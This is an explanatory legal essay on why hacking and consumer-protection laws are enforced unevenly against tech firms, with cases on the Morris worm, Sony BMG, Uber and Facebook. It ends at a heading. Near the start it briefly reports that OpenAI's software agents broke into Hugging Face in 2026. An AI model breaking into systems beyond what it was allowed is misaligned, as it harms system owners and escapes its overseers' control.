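# Why computer-crime and consumer-protection law is enforced unevenly against large technology companies, and whether that argues for new AI regulation

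## The laws, the enforcers and the meaning of uneven enforcement

United States federal law makes it a crime to break into a computer and prohibits businesses from deceiving their customers. Both rules apply to companies as well as to people, and both are older than modern artificial intelligence. Congress passed the first version of the main hacking statute in 1984, and the general ban on deceptive business practices goes back to 1938. Critics call enforcement uneven because prosecutors seldom charge large technology companies with hacking, and the penalties such companies pay for misleading consumers vary enormously.

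The question came up again in July 2026, when software agents built by the AI company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The lawyers and officials interviewed for *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) disagreed about which existing law, if any, could hold an AI company to account for such a break-in. Some people conclude that AI needs its own laws, while others reply that existing laws would be enough if enforcers used them. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of what the existing laws forbid, who can enforce them and how cases usually end.

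### The federal hacking statute

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is section 1030 of Title 18 (Crimes and Criminal Procedure) of the U.S. Code. It protects every computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which in practice means almost any device connected to the internet.

The basic offence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, § 1030(a)(2), is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it, even if nothing is damaged. Someone who is allowed to use the computer also commits the offence by taking information from it that they have no right to obtain. A first offence carries up to one year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private gain or to further another crime or civil wrong, or took information worth more than $5,000.

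Three more offences, all in § 1030(a)(5), concern damage, meaning harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems. They differ mainly in the mental element, which is what a defendant must have intended, known or recklessly ignored for an act to be a crime:

- Under (a)(5)(A), the offender knowingly sends a program, code or command and intends the damage it does. The maximum is ten years for a first offence that causes one of the serious harms on a statutory list, such as $5,000 of losses within a year, physical injury, or damage to ten or more computers.
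- Under (a)(5)(B), the offender intentionally gets in without authorisation and causes damage recklessly, which roughly means seeing the risk and going ahead anyway. The maximum is five years, again if one of the listed harms follows.
- Under (a)(5)(C), the offender intentionally gets in without authorisation and causes damage and financial loss, whether or not he or she foresaw either. The maximum for a first offence is one year.

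The requirements about damage loosen from one offence to the next, but all four offences require that somebody intended either the break-in or the damage. An engineer who negligently releases a program that breaks into a stranger's server on its own has therefore committed none of them.

Federal prosecutors follow an even narrower rule. The Justice Department's charging policy, *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, last revised in May 2022, allows an access charge only if the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. A charge of exceeding access also requires a boundary set in the computer's code or configuration; breaking a website's terms of service is not enough. Prosecutors should decline a case if the defendant was doing good-faith security research, meaning work to find or fix flaws in a way designed to avoid harm. But a novel technique or a new area of criminal activity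 is a reason to prosecute, because the need for deterrence is greater. The policy is internal guidance, which the department can rewrite without Congress.

Injured people and firms can also sue under the CFAA without waiting for the government, but this private right of action has tight limits. The victim must file within two years and show one of the more serious harms, such as $5,000 of loss in a year. The victim must also prove that the defendant violated the statute, including the required state of mind. Congress expressly barred CFAA suits over negligently designed software, which would be the most obvious claim for anyone harmed by a badly built program.

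### Section 5 and the state statutes

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in business. The FTC's overview of its powers (2025) sets out a test for each. A practice is deceptive if it involves a claim, omission or other conduct that matters to consumers and is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. Neither test depends on what the company knew or intended, so a company that sincerely believed its own false advertisement has still broken Section 5.

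The FTC usually cannot obtain penalties for a company's first offense. When it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, it can issue a complaint. The company may fight the case before an administrative judge or accept a consent order, a settlement that binds its future conduct without any admission of liability. If the company then violates the order, a court can fine it for each violation.

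The FTC can still seek penalties straight away if a company knowingly breaks one of the agency's formal trade rules, or breaks one of the narrower statutes to which Congress attached the same penalties. It can also do so if the company knew that the FTC had already condemned the practice in a case against someone else. That earlier case must have gone to a decision, so a settlement with one company doesn't let the FTC seek penalties from its competitors on this basis. To get refunds for consumers, the FTC may have to prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

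Congress built one kind of unevenness into the law. If two companies run the same misleading sign-up page and one is already under an order that forbids it, the FTC can ask a court to fine that company for every violation. The other may face only an order and perhaps refunds.

State consumer-protection law fills part of the gap. Every state has a statute against unfair or deceptive practices, enforced mainly by its attorney general. According to the National Law Review's *No Single AI Rulebook but Plenty of Investigators* (2026), attorneys general can use these statutes against AI companies even in states with no AI law, and 44 of them wrote jointly to the major companies in August 2025 to warn them about chatbots and children. California's Unfair Competition Law is especially broad. It covers "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so a company that breaks another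 statute can also be civilly liable under this one. The state can seek penalties without first obtaining an order.

| Who acts | Main law | Standard of proof | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | CFAA and other federal crimes | Beyond reasonable doubt | Prison for individuals; fines, forfeiture and restitution from individuals or companies |
| FTC | Section 5 | More likely than not | Binding orders and injunctions; refunds in some cases; penalties mostly for breaking an order or a rule |
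| State attorneys general | State consumer-protection law | More likely than not | Injunctions, refunds and penalties, depending on the state |
| Private parties | CFAA § 1030(g) and many state statutes, but not Section 5 | More likely than not | Compensation and injunctions |

The FTC cannot bring criminal charges over a deceptive practice and can only refer the matter to the Justice Department for prosecution. Criminal cases also require stronger proof than civil ones, so the same evidence can be too weak for a prosecution but strong enough for a civil case.

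### How a company commits a crime

A corporation cannot form an intention itself, so federal courts hold it responsible for the acts and intentions of its agents. They do this under *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), a doctrine from tort law that the Supreme Court extended to crimes in 1909. According to the Justice Department's *Principles of Federal Prosecution Of Business Organizations*, the manual that prosecutors follow in corporate cases, the employee or other agent must have acted within the scope of his or her duties and meant, at least in part, to benefit the company.

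Courts read both parts broadly. In a 1985 case, Automated Medical Laboratories argued that the guilty employee of its subsidiary had only been pursuing his own ambitions. The appeals court upheld the company's conviction because his advancement depended on the company doing well. The company need not have actually profited. A company policy against the conduct is no defence, and neither is a manager's express instruction against it. Federal law also generally ignores the employee's rank, whereas some states, according to *Corporations, Directors, And Officers*, hold a company criminally liable only for what its directors or senior managers do. The Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Criminal Liability* notes that the guilty employees ordinarily face prosecution too.

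In principle, a large company is liable for nearly any crime an employee commits on the job. When a company with a guilty employee escapes charges, it is usually because a prosecutor chose not to bring them rather than because the law has a gap. But if nobody in the company had the required intention, there is no crime to attribute to it, which makes break-ins by AI agents awkward to prosecute.

### How cases end

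The prosecutors' manual lists eleven factors to weigh before charging a company. They include the seriousness of the offence, how far up the company the wrongdoing went, the company's past record, whether it reported itself and cooperated, and whether a civil penalty would be enough. Another is the harm that a conviction would do to shareholders, employees and pensioners who had no part in the crime. The manual states that companies should be treated neither more leniently nor more harshly for being artificial persons. Still, convicting a company with 100,000 employees could harm many more innocent people than convicting one with ten, so the factor about harm to others is likely to favour large companies.

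Prosecutors can decide not to bring a case, which is called a declination, or they can settle it through one of two kinds of agreement. In a non-prosecution agreement, they file no charges if the company meets set conditions, such as paying a fine and reforming its internal controls. In a deferred prosecution agreement, they file charges but drop them later if the company meets the conditions. Both kinds of agreement should contain an agreed statement of what the company did, which makes them more of an admission than an FTC consent order. Otherwise, the company pleads guilty or goes to trial. Trials are rare, and *Corporate Crime and Punishment* (Lund and Sarin, 2021) counted only twelve companies convicted after one between 2006 and 2019.

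Congress did not design these agreements for big companies. *Cleaning Up the C-Suite*, Brandon Garrett's 2023 testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, traces deferred prosecution to a provision of the Speedy Trial Act of 1974 meant for first-time and juvenile non-violent offenders who might do better with a second chance than with a conviction. Before 2003, the Justice Department made fewer than five deferred or non-prosecution agreements with companies a year, according to *Soft on Corporate Crime*, a report by the consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen. They have since become the usual way to settle the largest cases. Courts have read the Speedy Trial Act as barring any real review of whether a deferred prosecution agreement is fair or wise, and non-prosecution agreements never come before a judge. Garrett asked Congress to add proper criteria for judicial approval to the act.

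The Justice Department now has a formal policy for declining to prosecute companies. *Department of Justice Releases First-Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy for All Criminal Cases* announced it in March 2026 as a single approach for all federal prosecutors outside antitrust. If a company reports its own misconduct, cooperates and repairs the harm, the department will decline to prosecute unless there are aggravating circumstances. A company that narrowly misses those terms, for instance because its good-faith report does not qualify as voluntary, still gets a non-prosecution agreement in most cases. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, in *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, these agreements last less than three years, require no outside monitor and set fines 50 to 75% below the bottom of the guideline range. For all other companies, prosecutors decide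 the outcome case by case.

The argument for this leniency is that a company that expects mercy may hand over evidence against guilty individuals whom the government would otherwise never find. The argument against it is that a company can weigh the likely penalty before it commits misconduct, so a lighter penalty deters it less.

### What it takes to deter a company

The standard way to think about that price comes from the economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, who treated offending as a choice that responds to the likelihood of punishment and to its severity. For a company that cares only about money and is neutral about risk, the model reduces to one line. Let *p* be the probability of a penalty, *F* its size and *G* the gain from breaking the law. The law deters the company only if

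*p* × *F* > *G*.

The left-hand side is the expected penalty. Suppose an invented company earns an extra $10 million by making its subscriptions confusing to cancel. There is a one in two chance that an enforcer notices, a one in two chance that an enforcer who notices takes up the case, and a four in five chance that the case succeeds. Together, these give a one in five chance of a penalty. If the penalty is $30 million, the expected penalty is $6 million, so the practice is profitable even though the fine is three times the gain. To deter the company, the fine would have to exceed $50 million, or the chance of paying $30 million would have to rise above one in three. If enforcers took up only half as many of the cases they noticed, the necessary fine would double to $100 million, so a quiet drop in their willingness to bring cases can cancel out a very public increase in fines.

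The size of a fine therefore means little by itself. Lund and Sarin found that companies prosecuted more than once were much larger than one-time offenders, and that their fines were about twice as big on average but tiny relative to their assets. They suggest that such fines may work more like parking tickets than deterrents. That is plausible, but in Becker's model the relevant comparison is with the gain from the offence, not the offender's wealth. A fine worth one day's revenue could be enough to deter a small violation. People use assets or revenue as a stand-in because outsiders seldom know the gain.

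The model also treats a company as a single calculating person. Lund and Sarin point out that shareholders bear a corporate fine, while the people who chose to break the law may have collected their bonuses and left. Shareholders could demand reform, but many do not pay attention, and share prices tend to recover once the company announces the fine. The right fine may also exceed the legal maximum or bankrupt the company. Lund and Sarin therefore favour penalties for guilty individuals, including the executives who made the offence possible.

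### Three meanings of "uneven"

People who complain of uneven enforcement may have any of three comparisons in mind.

One kind of unevenness is between individuals and companies. A person who breaks into a computer may go to prison, while a company whose staff do something similar may sign an agreement. Some of this is unavoidable, since nobody can imprison a corporation. The complaint is stronger when the company fares better because of its size or its lawyers, rather than because it is less guilty. Official priorities can also widen the difference. The National Law Review describes a June 2026 executive order that directs the Attorney General to prioritise criminal cases against individuals who use AI to break into computers.

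Another comparison is between companies that did similar things, but popular statistics can easily mislead here. In 2022, 81% of the companies that federal prosecutors charged had fewer than 50 employees, and 7% had 1,000 or more, according to figures in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Rick Claypool on No Publicity Declinations for Major Corporate Crime Cases*. Because the great majority of American companies are small, the first figure would be high even if prosecutors ignored size, so it does not establish a bias against small companies. A fair test would match companies by conduct and evidence, and nobody has the data to do that across all cases.

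The last comparison is between periods or jurisdictions. The same conduct may draw a record penalty under one administration and none under the next, or a penalty in Texas but not in Ohio. *Declining Corporate Prosecutions* (Garrett, 2020) describes falling federal penalties at a time when the Justice Department had been revising its charging policies for three decades. This unevenness matters for deterrence because a company deciding how to act today has to guess who will hold office when a case is brought. It can also be democratic, since voters may choose an administration that wants less enforcement.

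The case for new law depends partly on why enforcement is uneven. A statute that made AI companies liable without proof of intent would help where prosecutors cannot prove it, but would do little where an administration prefers not to bring cases.

### Why unevenness is hard to measure

Showing that enforcers treat two groups differently requires knowing how often each group breaks the law and how often it is punished. No one has the first number for corporate crime. The government runs large annual surveys of crime against individuals but has nothing comparable for crime by companies. Lund and Sarin used three substitutes: banks' reports of suspicious activity involving insiders, consumers' complaints about financial products, and whistleblowers' tips to the securities regulator. All three rose during the 2010s. Lund and Sarin acknowledge that the increase may reflect more misconduct, or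 more careful banks and better-known rewards for whistleblowers. None of the three measures covers hacking or was designed to capture deception by technology companies.

The second number is also incomplete, largely because the Justice Department does not publish declinations consistently, though it has a web page for them. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Corporate Crime Reporter in 2023 that defence lawyers openly aim for declinations that never become public, and that he did not know how many corporate investigations the department opens. Defence lawyers told the newsletter that the unpublished declinations are mostly in cases too weak to win, and that the department usually publishes those in which the company gives up its profits. If they are right, most of the unpublished cases did not involve leniency, but outsiders cannot check this.

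Other records are also incomplete. Garrett and the law librarian Jon Ashley have built a public registry of almost 5,000 federal corporate cases, and keeping it current has required lawsuits to obtain non-prosecution agreements that the government had not released. The department's manual now calls for publishing corporate agreements unless circumstances are exceptional. The FTC generally keeps its investigations confidential until it files a complaint.

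When a large company does something that looks unlawful and no case follows, there are at least four possible explanations: the authorities didn't notice, they investigated and found no violation, they found one but couldn't prove it, or they could have proved it and chose not to act. Only the last is clearly lenient, and all four look the same from outside. The way to make progress is to study incidents where a court record, a regulator's complaint or the company's own account has already established what happened, and to compare what the company did with any legal action that followed. These incidents are not a fair sample of corporate misconduct, because they exclude the best-hidden offences.

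## People convicted, companies settled with: the Morris worm, Sony BMG and Uber

Court records and regulators' files establish most of the facts in three older cases: the student Robert Morris's runaway program in 1988, Sony BMG's hidden software in 2005, and Uber's concealed data breach in 2016. Juries convicted Morris and Uber's security chief. Public authorities brought civil cases against Sony BMG and Uber, and both companies settled. No criminal charge against either company ever became public. Morris and the two companies did quite different things, which makes it harder to conclude from these outcomes that the law punishes people for computer crime and lets companies settle.

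### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year doctoral student in computer science at Cornell when he wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. According to the Second Circuit's opinion on his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to show how poor security was on computer networks. The worm could enter a machine through a flaw in either of two common programs, one for handling mail and one for looking up other users. It could also use a feature that let certain users of one computer into another without a password, or it could guess passwords.

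Morris did not intend the worm to crash computers. Several copies on one machine would slow it down and reveal the worm, so the program checked each computer for an existing copy before installing itself. But programmers could have blocked the worm by making their machines falsely report that they already had a copy, so Morris had it install itself anyway after every seventh such report. He badly underestimated how often the check would happen. On 2 November 1988 he released the worm from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to disguise its origin. Machines at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed or froze. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

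A jury convicted Morris under a provision that Congress added to the CFAA in 1986. The provision covered anyone who intentionally accessed a "federal interest computer" without authorisation and thereby damaged information or prevented its authorised use, causing at least $1,000 of loss. In May 1990 the trial judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Prosecutors had asked for the maximum of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to an Associated Press report in the Roanoke Times (1990). The computer scientist Gene Spafford (1994) noted that the sentence fell outside the federal sentencing guidelines.

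The main question in the appeal was what the word "intentionally" applied to. Morris argued that it covered the damage as well as the access, so the government had to prove he meant to stop other people from using their computers. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that it covered only the access. The judges compared the provision with its 1984 predecessor, which had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage. In 1986 Congress changed the word to "intentionally" and put it before the access alone. The Senate committee's report also linked the stricter word to access, explaining that it would protect people who got into someone else's files by accident.

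Some of the legislative history supported Morris. The same Senate report described the offence as aimed at people who "intentionally alter, damage, or destroy" data, and a House report called it a "malicious damage" felony. The court dismissed these passages as isolated language. Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authorised access, since he had accounts on several connected computers. The court rejected this because he had not used the mail and lookup programs for anything like their intended purpose, and because the worm guessed passwords on machines where he had no account.

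The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Despite the successful prosecution under the existing statute, *It's Virus Season Again, Has Your Computer Been Vaccinated?*, a law-review survey of computer-crime statutes, argued that federal and state laws were still not specific enough to police malicious software.

Congress has since split the damage offence into several, with heavier punishment for a guiltier state of mind. If someone released the same worm today, the easiest charge to prove would be § 1030(a)(5)(C), which doesn't require the offender to have foreseen the damage. The Second Circuit's reading of the old law therefore survives in the current text, but the maximum sentence for a first offence is now one year instead of five. For a five-year maximum, prosecutors would have to prove that the offender caused the damage recklessly. They could probably have proved this against Morris,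 because he built the worm's check for existing copies knowing that multiple copies could crash a computer, then deliberately weakened it. The offence of intentional damage, which carries up to ten years, would not apply.

An experiment that goes wrong can thus be a federal crime if someone meant to break in. Morris did, unlike a developer whose AI agent chooses its own target. His case alone cannot show favouritism towards companies, because no company was behind the worm.

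### Sony BMG's hidden software

Sony BMG, a joint venture of Sony and the German media group Bertelsmann, put software on its CDs to stop customers from copying the music. The FTC (2007) alleged that the company had licensed three such programs and placed them on more than 100 titles. Sony BMG began selling CDs with the most notorious program, XCP, in April 2005 and sold about three million of them. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Sony BMG Settles CD Rootkit Charges* (2007), the company shipped more than 12 million discs in 2005 with either XCP or a second program, and sold about seven million of them.

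When a customer played an XCP disc on a Windows computer, the software silently installed itself and then hid. Programmers call software that hides itself this way a rootkit. The researcher Mark Russinovich exposed it in 2005. Computerwoche's *Sony settles with FTC on rootkit fracas* reports that Sony first denied there was any problem, then made halting efforts to provide a way to remove the software.

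The concealment was dangerous because attackers learned how the software worked and began writing malicious programs that it would also hide on customers' computers, as Digital Trends' *Sony BMG Settles DRM Case with FTC* explained. Removing the software was risky too, since some people damaged their computers trying.

Customers filed a class action against Sony BMG before the state attorneys general and the FTC pursued it, according to Neowin's *FTC finally settles with Sony BMG over rootkit*. Sony BMG settled with all of them. In December 2006 it agreed to pay more than 40 states a total of over $4 million, according to the Associated Press' *Sony BMG Settles Anti-Piracy CDs Charges* (2007). It also promised refunds of up to $175 to people who had harmed their computers while trying to remove the software, according to the Arizona Attorney General's *Terry Goddard Announces Claims Process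 in SONY BMG Settlement*.

The penalties were small. In California, they came to about $1.40 per buyer. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Lockyer Announces Settlement with SONY BMG* listed $622,000 in penalties, plus $128,000 in costs and fees, and estimated that 450,000 Californians had bought discs covered by the refund terms.

In January 2007 the FTC announced its own settlement, which became final that June. Sony BMG had to exchange the discs, pay up to $150 towards each customer's repairs, and get consent before installing such software again. It did not admit breaking the law. For a first offence, an order of this kind was the most the FTC could realistically get.

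Sony BMG may have lost money on the copy protection overall, even though the penalties look trivial for a large record company. Its payments to the states come to roughly 60 cents for each protected disc sold in 2005, but it also had to replace discs, pay for repairs and settle the class action. Nobody outside the company could measure how much revenue, if any, it gained by preventing copying.

No criminal charge against Sony BMG or its staff ever became public. Many people find this striking, because a private individual who secretly installed a rootkit on millions of computers could expect an FBI investigation. The FTC's chairman, Deborah Platt Majoras, said that "consumers' computers belong to them" and called secret installations that create security risks unlawful. But she was enforcing Section 5, which does not require the proof of intent that a prosecutor would have needed.

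Prosecutors would have struggled to show intentional damage, because Sony BMG meant to limit copying and conceal a program, and the security hole looks like a careless side effect. They could have replied that altering a computer to hide files from its owner is itself damage, and that this was deliberate. Sony BMG would also have disputed that the access was unauthorised, since customers put the discs into their own computers, although agreeing to play music is hardly agreeing to a hidden program. Prosecutors would also have had to prove that someone at Sony BMG had a guilty state of mind. The company had licensed the software, so its staff may have known only what the suppliers told them.

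I would not call the case hopeless on these facts, but it was far from certain.

 Nobody outside the Justice Department knows whether prosecutors ever considered it.

### Uber's concealed breach

Uber, unlike Sony BMG, was the victim of a hack, and its legal trouble came from hiding it. An earlier, smaller breach happened in 2014, when an outsider found a login key for Uber's cloud storage in code that an employee had accidentally made public on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The outsider used the key to reach a file with the names and licence numbers of about 50,000 drivers. Uber reported this breach, and the FTC began to investigate its security. In May 2015 the agency sent Uber formal questions about any breach since January 2014, including any that had yet to happen. Uber accepted these facts as true in its *Non-Prosecution Agreement* with the U.S. Department of Justice.

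Uber hired Joe Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, as its security chief in April 2015. On 4 November 2016 he testified to the FTC about how the company stored its data. Ten days later he received an email from someone who had copied Uber's database. Two hackers had used stolen passwords to get into Uber's private code on GitHub, where they found a key to the company's cloud storage. They took about 57 million user records, including some 600,000 driver's licence numbers.

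The hackers demanded a six-figure sum, and Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws. Under the programme's policy, using a cloud key to copy user data was "not cool", and participants could publicise a flaw once Uber had fixed it. Sullivan instead had the hackers sign non-disclosure agreements, which forbade them to reveal the hack and falsely stated that they had taken no data. The hackers withdrew the money before Uber had identified them or received assurances that they had deleted the data.

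Meanwhile, Uber's lawyers told the FTC that the company had encrypted all new database backups since August 2014. The stolen backup was newer than that and unencrypted, but the lawyers did not know about the breach. Sullivan knew, and he saw their draft without correcting it. In April 2017 he approved a letter asking the FTC to close its investigation. The agency announced a proposed settlement that August, still unaware of the second breach. The breach became public only because Uber changed its chief executive. Dara Khosrowshahi, who replaced Travis Kalanick, received a misleading summary from Sullivan and had the matter investigated further. In November 2017 he fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach.

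The FTC withdrew the settlement and negotiated a stricter one, which required Uber to report future breaches and undergo outside privacy assessments every two years for twenty years. The states went further, and in September 2018 Uber agreed to pay $148 million to all 50 states and the District of Columbia, mainly for failing to tell drivers promptly about the breach. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, titled its piece on the settlement *Following Lax FTC Action, State AGs Fine Uber $148 Million* (2018). That criticism is only partly fair, because the states could impose penalties under their breach-notification laws, while the FTC had little power to fine a first offender.

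The payment comes to almost $250 for each driver whose licence number the hackers took, far more than Sony BMG paid per customer. The money went to the states rather than directly to the drivers, as the Los Angeles Times' *Uber to pay $148 million in settlement over 2016 data breach* (2018) reported.

### The case against Sullivan

The hackers, Brandon Glover and Vasile Mereacre, pleaded guilty in 2019 to their parts in an extortion conspiracy that had also targeted LinkedIn, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Man and Canadian National Plead Guilty*. In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of two felonies: obstructing the FTC's investigation and misprision, which means knowing about a felony and concealing it.

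Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but in May 2023 Judge William Orrick gave Sullivan three years' probation, a $50,000 fine and 200 hours of community service. Orrick had received 186 letters about the sentence, many from security executives who feared that they could go to prison for doing their jobs. He doubted that the writers understood the facts. Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023) quoted him as saying that in a similar case tomorrow, even a defendant with "the character of Pope Francis" would go to prison.

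Sullivan appealed, and the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Sullivan* (2025) upheld both convictions. On misprision, he argued that the non-disclosure agreements had retroactively authorised the hackers' access, leaving no felony to conceal. The court held that authorisation is judged at the time of access. If a company could grant permission retroactively, it could also withdraw it retroactively, making an honest researcher's lawful work a crime. Hackers could also steal data and demand retroactive permission as part of the ransom.

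Sullivan argued that he personally had no duty to tell the FTC anything, and that the jury might have convicted him of obstruction merely for staying silent. The court replied that Uber undisputedly had such a duty, and that any jury that found he had withheld the information to obstruct the FTC must also have found that he caused Uber to break its duty. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2026.

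Under the reasoning on obstruction, the duty to disclose belonged to Uber, which makes the company's treatment more striking. The only person convicted of obstruction was an employee who caused Uber to breach that duty.

### Why Uber escaped charges

Uber signed its non-prosecution agreement in July 2022, shortly before Sullivan's trial. It accepted responsibility for what its officers and employees had done, promised to help prosecute Sullivan, and paid no criminal fine. Prosecutors also promised not to charge Uber over any other conduct its lawyers had already disclosed to them. Readers of the published text can't tell what that conduct was, or whether there was any.

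Prosecutors had a case against Uber under existing law. Sullivan hid the breach in the course of his job and at least partly for Uber's benefit, which is enough to make a company liable. Prosecutors chose not to bring the case, and their reasons are on record.

The most persuasive reason for leniency is that Uber cooperated. Its new managers revealed a breach that no government agency knew about, then supplied documents and made employees available for interview. Such leniency can even strengthen deterrence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that new managers who discover an old cover-up report it 10% of the time when the penalty is $300 million, and that it would otherwise stay hidden. The expected penalty is then $30 million. If halving the penalty raises reporting to 50%, the expected penalty rises to $75 million. But if it raises reporting only to 15%, the expected penalty falls to $22.5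 million, and the leniency weakens deterrence.

It is unclear which of these describes Uber. Khosrowshahi was trying to distance the company from its old reputation and, by 2018, was preparing to sell shares to the public, so he had good reasons to disclose the breach regardless of what prosecutors offered. Uber also disclosed it a year late, though the law had required disclosure all along.

A second reason is that much of the guilt was Sullivan's own. He hid the breach from the general counsel and from the lawyers dealing with the FTC, so part of the company was deceived too. But the secret went beyond his team, which weakens this argument. The Ninth Circuit found that Sullivan told Kalanick, then the chief executive, that the hackers had signed. Sullivan's supporters say Kalanick first heard of the breach within hours, while the Los Angeles Times cited a report that he heard a month later.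 The Record's *Ex-Uber CSO given three-year probation sentence, avoids prison after guilty verdict* reports that at the sentencing Orrick called Kalanick "at least as culpable" as Sullivan and asked why Kalanick had not been charged. The prosecutor declined to answer. Kalanick has not had a trial at which to contest the judge's view, and the evidence against him may have been weaker. Still, Orrick's remarks are a reason to think that the most senior person, as well as the company, may have been treated favourably.

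Prosecutors also gave weight to Uber's spending on the $148 million state settlement, new compliance staff and security programmes. Critics of corporate settlements argue that this lets firms buy their way out of a conviction. Uber could hire a chief legal officer, a chief ethics officer and a privacy chief and cite them as evidence of reform, while an individual defendant has nothing comparable to offer. Mereacre pleaded guilty and testified at Sullivan's trial, but he still has a felony conviction. However, he had carried out the hack and the extortion, and Uber was the victim of both. Uber had also agreed to pay the states nearly four years before its agreement with prosecutors, so it was not paying to avoid charges, even if the payment later helped.

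### The argument from harm to others

The Uber agreement does not include the best-known argument for sparing companies, that a conviction hurts people who did nothing wrong. The usual example is Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that prosecutors charged in 2002 with obstructing an investigation of its client Enron. The firm collapsed and its staff had to find other work. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury incorrectly, but that was too late to save the firm.

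Andersen was unusually vulnerable to a conviction because it sold trust in its audits, and an audit firm with a criminal conviction cannot audit listed companies. People do not choose a taxi or a music CD on the same basis. Uber might have lost some operating permits if convicted, but passengers probably would not have stopped using it over a concealed breach that it had already admitted five years earlier.

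The argument is also too broad. It would rule out sending parents to prison, which courts do regularly even though it harms children who did nothing wrong. The sensible, narrower conclusion is that prosecutors should avoid penalties that would destroy a business for one department's crime. They can often do that and still bring charges, either by asking for a moderate fine or by deferring the case.

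### How far the cases are comparable

Morris broke into other people's computers on purpose. Sony BMG put concealed software on its customers' computers, but arguably with a kind of consent and without meaning to cause harm. Uber misled a regulator but did not break into any computers. Morris's conviction and Uber's agreement therefore concerned different crimes, committed almost thirty years apart under different charging policies. Sony BMG's conduct was the closest to Morris's, but the absence of charges may reflect a weak case as easily as a lenient prosecutor.

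The comparison between Uber and its security chief, Sullivan, is much better because both were answerable to the same prosecutors for the same cover-up, on the same evidence. Only Sullivan was convicted of a felony. This is evidence of unequal treatment, though Uber's disclosure and cooperation explain at least part of the difference.

The punishments differed less than the words "convicted" and "settled" suggest. Neither Morris nor Sullivan went to prison, and Uber paid the states almost 3,000 times what Sullivan was fined. But both men received criminal records, which the companies avoided. If Orrick's warning holds, the next executive in Sullivan's position will go to prison, while a company that cooperates as Uber did can still expect an agreement.

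## Meta: the 2019 privacy penalty and the expected cost of fraudulent advertising

Uber paid the states $148 million for hiding its data breach but paid the FTC nothing. Ten months later, in July 2019, the FTC obtained $5 billion from Facebook, now called Meta. The FTC had gained no new powers in between, but it accused Facebook of breaking a consent order the company had signed in an earlier case.

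### The order that Facebook broke

In 2011, the FTC first accused Facebook of deceiving its users. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (Chopra, 2019) summarises that complaint. The FTC alleged that Facebook had made public some information that users had marked as private, such as their lists of friends. It also alleged that Facebook had told users that outside apps could see only the data the apps needed, when they could see nearly everything, and that Facebook had shared personal information with advertisers after promising not to.

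Facebook settled without paying a fine. The consent order, which became final in August 2012, barred it from misrepresenting how it protected users' information. The order also required Facebook to get users' express consent before overriding their privacy choices, and to run a privacy programme that an outside assessor would check every two years.

According to the FTC, Facebook broke the order within months. Its main privacy page had carried a notice that apps used by a person's friends could also collect that person's data. Four months after the order became final, Facebook removed the notice but kept sharing the data. In April 2014 it announced that it would stop letting apps collect data about users' friends, but it told developers of existing apps they could continue for another year. The FTC alleged that some sharing continued until at least June 2018. Chopra cited internal documents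 showing that Facebook tolerated excessive data collection by apps that spent enough on its advertising and cut off apps that spent less.

One developer who kept his access harvested data through a personality quiz and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm whose clients included Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The quiz gathered data from roughly 87 million profiles, according to *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026). News reports revealed this in March 2018, and the FTC opened an investigation.

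### Why the earlier order mattered

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5, so Facebook paid no penalty for the deception alleged in 2011. After 2012, a court could fine it up to $42,530 for each violation of the order. At that rate, about 118,000 violations would add up to $5 billion, and Chopra estimated that tens of millions of Americans were affected. The theoretical maximum was therefore far more than any court would have awarded.

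The 2019 complaint also alleged a new breach of Section 5. Facebook had collected phone numbers for a security feature and also used them for advertising without telling users. That count alone would probably have led to another order and no fine. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) records that the government sued under both Section 5(a), the general ban on deception, and Section 5(l), which sets the penalties for breaking an order.

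The argument for sparing first offenders is reasonable when the law is unclear, but weak when a company has told plain falsehoods. "Unfair" and "deceptive" are broad words, and a company may not know that a practice is unlawful until the FTC objects to it. But Facebook did not need an order to learn that it should not tell users their data was private while apps were collecting it.

Even supporters of the settlement wanted to change the rule. In *Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson*, Wilson (2019) asked Congress to let the FTC fine companies for their first privacy violations. In *Statement by FPF CEO Jules Polonetsky*, Polonetsky (2019), who headed the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, argued that the case showed the need for stronger penalty powers.

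### The terms of the settlement

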